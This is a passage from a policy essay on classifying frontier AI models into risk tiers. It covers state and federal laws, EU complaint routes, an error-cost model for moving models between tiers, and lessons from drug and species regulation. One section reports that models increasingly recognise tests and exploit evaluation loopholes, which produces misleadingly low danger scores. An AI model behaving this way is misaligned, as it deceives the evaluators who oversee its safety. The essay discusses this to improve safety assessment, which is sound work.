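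The law has no procedure for contesting coverage because coverage depends on whether a developer exceeds the compute and revenue figures, not on a presumption about its model's abilities. The lack of a procedure is not very harsh, since covered developers mainly have to publish and report information. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. But a developer can lawfully change a threshold in its framework that it finds inconvenient, if it explains the change and follows the new threshold.

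From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The legislature would then have to pass any change. This process is slower than adopting an EU delegated act, and it makes a change harder for a company to obtain by lobbying a single agency.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It applies from 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach to frameworks. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law lets developers make the initial classification of their own models, though the office could in time acquire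 the expertise to question it.

### The federal proposals and the White House accord

The federal proposals of autumn 2026 go further than the state laws because they would let the government stop a model. The proposals differ over what the government would have to prove.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. They also had reason to worry that testers would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was imprecise.

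A court should arguably be involved, because an administration could otherwise block a model to punish a company it disliked. But the standard of proof would be hard to meet. Even Anthropic, with full access to Claude Opus 4, could not settle whether the model was dangerous. A government with less access could seldom prove an imminent catastrophe before release, so most doubtful models would be released.

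Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) puts more of the work on developers. They would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training before a dangerous model exists and can be stolen. But evidence about an untrained model is mostly forecasts, so the government could almost never use this power if it had to meet a standard as strict as the one in the leaked draft. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Costly assessments could keep out smaller rivals unless the law applied only to the few developers training the largest models.

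The White House accord, which companies signed in September, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check. An audit could reveal whether a company had followed its own rules in classifying a model, but it would not require the company to satisfy the government before release.

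### Where outsiders can start a review

Anyone with an interest can petition American agencies to reclassify a drug or a species, but the AI Act has no equivalent for models. The Act's complaint procedures mostly concern whether a provider has broken the rules for its model's tier.

| Who | What they can do in the EU | Can they ask for a new classification? |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific panel | Send a qualified alert by majority vote | Yes |
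| National market authorities | Ask the Commission to use its powers when their own work requires it | Only indirectly |
| Companies building on a model | Complain that its provider has broken its duties | No |
| People who work with a provider | Report possible violations confidentially | Only indirectly, for example by revealing a failure to notify |
| Members of the public | Complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |

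The limits on complaints are fairly strict. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, but the classification rules are in Articles 51 and 52. According to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, the public's complaint tool covers AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive authority. A biologist who thought that a model below the compute threshold was dangerous would do best to persuade members of the scientific panel.

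The Future of Life Institute suggests another possible route, which is to complain to a national authority. Anyone may do so about a suspected breach of the Act, and the authority can ask the Commission to investigate. The article on complaints does not clearly limit them to AI systems, so it might also cover the underlying models, although the Institute acknowledges that this reading is unconfirmed.

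In California, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A report could draw attention to a model that has already caused trouble, but it does not oblige the developer to reconsider the model's tier.

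## What rules for upgrades and downgrades would suit AI models?

AI laws and company policies contain detailed rules for moving a model into a stricter tier but far fewer for moving it out. A rule for either direction has to weigh the risk of imposing needless safeguards on a harmless model against the risk of leaving a dangerous one without the safeguards it needs. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

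### The cost of each mistake

Ordinary decision theory gives a way to compare the two mistakes. Suppose that:

- p is the probability that a model is dangerous enough to need the stricter tier
- F is the cost of keeping needless safeguards on a harmless model for one review period
- M is the average extra harm from leaving a dangerous model without those safeguards for the same period

In the stricter tier, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × F, because the safeguards are needless only if the model is harmless. In the looser tier it is p × M. The stricter tier is therefore the better choice when

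p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

If F is 1 and M is 19, the line is at 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. A developer following this rule would upgrade a model with a 6 per cent chance of being dangerous, even though it is probably harmless.

Moving a model between tiers also costs something. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes what Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade involved. Engineers had to build classifiers into the company's production systems, staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that served the models on other platforms had to run the same classifiers. If each move has a one-off cost K, it is worth making only when it saves more than K. For an upgrade, that means

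p × M − (1 − p) × F > K, or p > (F + K) ÷ (F + M).

For a downgrade, it means

(1 − p) × F − p × M > K, or p < (F − K) ÷ (F + M).

With K at 0.4, the developer should upgrade the model above 7 per cent, downgrade it below 3 per cent, and otherwise keep it in its current tier.

| Case | F | M | K | Upgrade above | Downgrade below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves are free | 1 | 19 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
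| Moves have a cost | 1 | 19 | 0.4 | 7% | 3% |
| The danger is about five times worse | 1 | 99 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| The model stays in use for four periods | 4 | 76 | 0.4 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| A newer model replaces it after half a period | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9% | 1% |

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 companies below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. The formula still helps to separate good reasons for making downgrades harder from bad ones.

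Severity alone does not justify a gap between the upgrade and downgrade lines. A larger M lowers both lines, so an upgrade needs weaker evidence of danger and a downgrade needs stronger evidence of safety. The gap is 2K ÷ (F + M), which shrinks as M grows and disappears when changing tiers imposes no burden (K = 0).

This one-period model compares costs up to the next review and leaves out what the developer might learn by waiting. The last two rows of the table lengthen or shorten the period, assuming that F and M grow in proportion to time in use while K does not. When an AI model will soon be replaced, there is less time to recover the cost of moving it, so the lines are further apart.

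Noisy tests are a better reason for a gap, provided that moves cost something. With only one line, a model whose estimated risk wavered around it would move up and down repeatedly, and the developer would pay K each time. The Red List's five-year wait prevents the same problem with animal counts. If moves were free, the developer could follow the latest estimate.

Some tests also err towards making models look safe. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing, and that 90 per cent of harmless models and 10 per cent of dangerous ones get a low score. A low score then reduces the probability of danger to 2.7 per cent, enough for a downgrade. But if 30 per cent of dangerous models get a low score because they recognise the test, the probability after a low score is 7.7 per cent, which is above the line for an upgrade. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become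 more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers therefore have reason to discount the low scores on which a downgrade usually depends.

The third good reason is that some downgrades are irreversible. Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, which would leave any danger in place for five review periods. Keeping the model hosted for one more period would cause a loss of 1 but establish whether it is dangerous. Publishing now is better only if (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 95, so p, the probability that the model is dangerous, must be below about 1 per cent. For a hosted model that the developer could return to the higher tier without loss, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

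### What a delay costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The Endangered Species Act allows about two years for a listing, and a temporary drug order lasts about as long before any extension. At the current rate, the best AI score would rise by about 28 points in that time. AI providers must wait six months before they can ask the European Commission for a reassessment. In six months the best score would rise by about 7 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155 in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 the following June. If progress became twice as fast, the rise over six months would be about 14 points.

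The index measures general ability, so it cannot be used to tell how many dangerous thresholds lie within 28 points. It is also imprecise for individual models. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Fable 5's score is more than 6 points wide, almost as much as six months of progress.

The error-cost formula can also measure the effect of delay. Suppose the review period is six months, F is 1, M is 19, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Leaving it in the looser tier costs 1.9 per period, against 0.9 in the stricter tier, so waiting two years for an upgrade would cost an extra 4, ten times the cost of the move. If the chance of danger is only 1 per cent, waiting two years for a downgrade costs about an extra 3.2. Whatever the burden of proof, a slow procedure can do more damage than a slightly misplaced threshold between tiers.

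### How AI models differ from drugs and species

Evidence about an AI model goes out of date much faster than evidence about a drug, because developers keep replacing the model. A 1970 study of heroin can still be useful because the molecule has not changed. According to the dates in Epoch AI's list, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026, with five other Opus models in between. As newer models appear, evidence about older ones applies less and less to the models people are using, though the older ones do not become harmless.

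Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. Drugs also leak out of legal channels, but each dose is used up and someone has to make the next one, whereas people can copy weights indefinitely. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone downloads a copy, the developer can no longer monitor or limit its use, revoke access, update its safeguards or withdraw it. They cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

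The people who judge a model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. Drug companies also run trials of their own products, but the FDA decides whether the results are good enough. An AI developer holds the evidence, chooses the tests and makes the decision under its own framework.

AI is easier to regulate than drugs in one respect, because a company that hosts a model can tighten its safeguards for every user at once and record how people use it. No drug regulator can do that with pills already in people's homes. Much of K is the cost of building safeguards for the first time, and switching existing ones back on costs much less. A hosted model can therefore move between tiers fairly cheaply if the developer keeps the stricter tier's safeguards in working order.

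### Expiry dates and deadlines

AI developers or regulators could borrow several rules from drug and species law. Toh and Jain have proposed parts of some of these rules for AI, and Anthropic already follows parts of others. Apart from those parts, the specific versions recommended here are inferences from drug and species law.

A temporary drug order lapses unless officials complete the ordinary process in time. A similar rule for AI could remove a model's safeguards because nobody had settled whether it was dangerous. This could have happened to Opus 4, since Karnofsky wrote more than nine months after its precautionary upgrade that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the remaining chance of danger was, say, 10 per cent, and safeguards were required above 5 per cent, letting them lapse would have been a mistake.

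It would be better for the upgrade decision to expire after six months while the safeguards stay in place. The developer would then have to publish a new estimate of the risk and confirm the upgrade, renew it as provisional or reverse it. To renew it, the developer would have to say what evidence was missing and who was collecting it. This would keep the pressure of a deadline without treating an unfinished study as proof of safety. A developer might still renew the upgrade with the same paragraph every time, so an outside evaluator should write the estimate after the second renewal.

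Deadlines work best when something happens automatically if officials miss them, as when Congress ordered the scheduling of GHB. For AI, the stricter tier's safeguards could apply to any model whose review is overdue. Most companies would first need a timetable for evaluating their models. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies at 10 per cent or less for committing to regular evaluations. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored much higher because it promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

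Developers run their own tests, so they can always meet a deadline by testing less, much as Anthropic found with its old three-month interval. A deadline therefore needs a minimum standard for a finished review, such as testing a version of the model without safety training and giving it the tools an attacker would have.

A request for looser controls needs a different default. If the regulator misses the deadline, keeping the safeguards is safer than an automatic downgrade, which would expose the public to risk because of the regulator's backlog. But the regulator then has little reason to hurry, so it should at least have to explain the delay publicly, and the developer should be able to ask a court to set a date. The Rio Grande chub's long wait shows that going to court can take longer than most AI models stay current, so this remedy would mainly help with models that people use for years.

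### Outside evaluators and separate decisions

Petitions have helped direct the Fish and Wildlife Service to species that needed protection, but outsiders may find it harder to gather evidence for a petition about an AI model. They can study a fish without anyone's permission, whereas AI evaluators often need the developer's cooperation to test a model without its safeguards. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time the evaluators finish.

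A right to petition would therefore work only for evaluators who also had access to the model. They should have to provide no more than the "substantial information" required of a species petition, and should get an answer within weeks. They should be able to challenge a threshold or a whole family of models as well as a single release, so that petitions don't go out of date. The developer could answer petitions at first, with a right of appeal to any regulator that had the power to decide.

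Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. None of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study promised to let outsiders write up their findings without interference. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since gone part of the way, by letting external reviewers of the company's Risk Reports publish anything except confidential information, including concerns about the company's conduct. But the company decides, at least initially, what counts as confidential, and the policy requires a review only in limited circumstances.

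Petitions might flood a small safety team, as the Center for Biological Diversity's petition for 404 species flooded the Fish and Wildlife Service. Accepting petitions only from a limited number of accredited evaluators would reduce the problem, but it would also shut out people who have good evidence and no accreditation. They should be able to submit their findings through an accredited evaluator.

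American drug law separates the scientific evaluation from the decision. This separation is weaker within a company because the evaluators and decision-makers have the same employer. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group 90 per cent for its role as an advisory committee, one of the highest marks in their study, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse those decisions, though that check is also internal.

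Toh and Jain recommend that national AI safety institutes or another independent body certify which tier a system belongs in. They also want an international standards body to publish the criteria and required evidence for each tier, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols. Anthropic similarly recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

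Slow evaluation is one difficulty. The health department took 39 months to evaluate five sedatives, and in that time several generations of AI models would have been replaced. Another difficulty is that few organisations can do the work. Anthropic describes external review as an experiment because it has no well-established organisations or procedures to draw on. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which would show demand for their services.

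The independent body could work faster if it had to judge only whether a developer's evidence was good enough to rule out a dangerous capability. Its decision would bind the developer, who would still choose how to design the safeguards and whether to release the model. The health department's evaluation of a drug covers far more, so a specialist body should be able to decide in weeks. The model would remain under the stricter tier's safeguards until it did.

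### Loosening controls in steps

CITES requires a species to leave its lists one appendix at a time. Its six-year timetable would make no sense for AI, but developers could still lift restrictions in steps, with each step covering more users. A developer could remove a classifier first for a few vetted laboratories, then for all vetted organisations, and then for everyone. It would look for signs of misuse at each step and return to the previous step if it found any.

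Anthropic already gives vetted users exemptions from some classifiers, so the first step would not be new. But monitoring might miss a small number of people planning an attack among millions of conversations, so a month without obvious signs of misuse would not prove that the change was safe. The steps would reveal common kinds of misuse more reliably than rare catastrophic ones.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be one of these steps, because it cannot be reversed. It is closer to taking a species off every list at once and losing the power to relist it. Toh and Jain say the test for such a release should be whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them by further training. If they do not, evaluators should judge the model as though it had no safeguards. The 1 per cent threshold in the earlier example suits models with published weights, while a hosted model could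 use a threshold closer to 5 per cent.

Schedule I restricts the research needed to move a drug out of it. AI classifiers could do the same if they stopped independent scientists from finding out what a model can do. In both of their upper tiers, Toh and Jain would require access for auditors and for red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave. That seems right, and a deadline for answering applications would also help. American law now gives the DEA 60 days to answer applications for marijuana research.

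The objection is that a researcher with an unrestricted model has access to what the tier is supposed to control. An attacker could pose as a researcher or steal a researcher's account. But a developer can keep the model on its own computers, record every session and withdraw access, so this research is easier to supervise than research with a drug kept in a scientist's lab. The developer should not be the only one deciding who gets access, because it could favour researchers who were unlikely to embarrass it.

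### Families of models and a log of reasons

Regulators sometimes classify a whole group of substances or species when they are numerous and similar. Grouping has an extra advantage for AI because it spreads the work of a move across several models. A developer may gain little from studying one model it will replace in ten weeks, but much more from studying a line of models it will keep updating. Anthropic already expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports, provided it can justify the grouping.

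Models that share a name can differ widely in capability. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 and the smaller GPT-5 nano, released on the same day, scored 141, a gap larger than six months of progress at the frontier. A single tier for both would either place needless controls on GPT-5 nano or leave GPT-5 with dangerously few.

Changes made after release cause a different problem, because someone can retrain a published model, combine it with another or connect it to tools. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of the original therefore provides little information about its derivatives. Under the rule for families, if evaluators find a dangerous ability in a model, they should presume that models built from it have the ability too, until someone shows otherwise. But if they find no danger in the original, each substantially changed version still needs its own assessment. A quick way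 to move weaker models in a family to a lower tier would avoid the main problem with the fentanyl rule, which put thousands of substances in the strictest schedule without one.

The last rule is the cheapest. Red List assessors record why a species changed category, and AI developers could do the same for every change to a model's tier, its safeguards or the thresholds. Anthropic already logs changes to its policy, but Stelling and colleagues found changes at two other companies that came without a clear justification:

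- xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to letting outside testers probe its safeguards. The August version dropped that commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.
- Google DeepMind's second framework described one AI research threshold with the example of doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. The third compares progress only with "historical rates".

Neither change proves that the company became less careful, because its internal practice may have stayed the same. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company made the changes because it learned something or because it wanted more flexibility.

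A developer that logs its own tier changes can choose flattering reasons for them. Two rules based on the Red List's method would make that harder. First, the log should use a fixed set of reasons, such as a change in the model, new test results, a corrected mistake or revised criteria. Second, whenever a developer revises a threshold, it should publish how its recent models would have been classified under both the old and the new wording. Readers could then see whether the revision had moved a model into a looser tier. Some details would have to stay secret for security reasons, but a developer can usually disclose the category of the reason without helping attackers.

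### Should it be harder to move a model down than up?

Toh and Jain would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the looser tier. They assign a system the highest tier indicated by any of its capability, autonomy, setting of use, purpose or safety record, and a developer cannot lower the tier by declaring a harmless purpose. If the developer has not shown that the system meets its tier's safety requirements, users get the narrowest access that the tier allows, or the system goes provisionally into the next tier up "until the evidence is supplied". Toh and Jain are writing about who may use a system when it is first classified, so applying their rule to later downgrades is an inference, though a natural one.

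There are good reasons for a strict default. The developer has the evidence, and a strict default gives it a reason to share it. Low test scores have also become less reliable, and mistakenly publishing weights can't be undone. Toh and Jain acknowledge the benefits of open weights, including private use on people's own computers, independent auditing and better support for neglected languages. Their lowest tier and part of the middle one preserve those benefits, so the heavier burden applies mostly to the most capable systems.

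But waiting "until the evidence is supplied" works only if someone can supply it. A large trial did not settle the question for Opus 4. When an ability is hard to test, a heavy burden of proof can therefore make the classification permanent, as happened with marijuana under the five-part test. The burden is easier to defend for a release of weights than for a hosted model whose safeguards the developer could restore within days.

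Karnofsky comes closest to arguing for equal burdens. He wants people to judge a change to a safety policy on its merits, without presuming that change is good or bad. He writes, "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He was defending Anthropic's revision of its own policy, not discussing a model's tier, so applying his view to tiers is again an inference.

Karnofsky's best argument is that needless safeguards can reduce safety. The people who must comply with a rigid requirement are often those who would otherwise do more useful safety work. If they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Expensive measures with little benefit can also turn others against safety policies in general. Karnofsky is unsure whether even the protections against misuse of Anthropic's models for weapons were worth the effort. On this view, F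 includes the risk that the same people could have reduced elsewhere, so counting only lost revenue underestimates it.

The burden of proof can be the same for upgrades and downgrades and still be cautious. The first row of the table uses a 5 per cent probability of danger as the threshold for both, well below the point where danger is more likely than not. This is a good rule for a hosted model if the model is easy to move between tiers and the tests are reasonably reliable.

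The person estimating the risk may gain from a particular answer. A developer saves money when it moves a model down, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. Upgrades and downgrades could therefore require the same standard of evidence but different levels of scrutiny. A developer could upgrade a model on its own judgement, but an outsider would have to check the estimate before a downgrade. This combination is an inference from the two positions, and neither Karnofsky nor Toh and Jain proposes it.

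Karnofsky and Anthropic also offer the best case for relying on regular risk reports instead of escalating tiers. A threshold requires a yes or no, even though the evidence often supports only a wide range of probabilities, and companies have less reason to be candid when a yes has burdensome consequences. Karnofsky says a Risk Report only has to describe the current level of risk, "whatever it is". It can cover a company's internal models as well as its public ones, and a new report every few months can keep pace with new releases better than a fixed list of requirements.

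Some evidence suggests that writing reports changes behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and it describes that report as an early form of Risk Report. Karnofsky recalls that when colleagues later considered changing a classifier or exempting a customer, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He says this discouraged changes that would increase risk, but did not rule out any particular change.

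Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic's higher tiers had stopped motivating people. The ASL-3 protections against misuse were difficult but achievable, and many teams worked on them. The next level seemed to require defences against states, and he thought the company could not build these in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic's new roadmap sets nearer goals, and Karnofsky compares this to a runner who does better by aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

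However, a report does not stop a company from proceeding, which the older commitments were meant to do. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) criticises Anthropic for abandoning them. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the policy forces a company to write a good report. He expects outsiders to compare reports and put pressure on companies with weaker ones, but acknowledges that how much they apply will depend on how worried people are about AI. That is a weak basis for controlling a serious risk, especially when a company can redact the most important evidence.

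Anthropic still uses thresholds in practice. Each Risk Report must discuss whether the company has crossed them, and crossing the biological ones still commits it to particular protections. A report can also give the estimated probability of danger with its range, while a threshold published in advance determines what the developer does about it. If the estimate were between 2 and 10 per cent and the threshold were 5 per cent, readers would know that the evidence was inconclusive and that the model's tier depended on the default.
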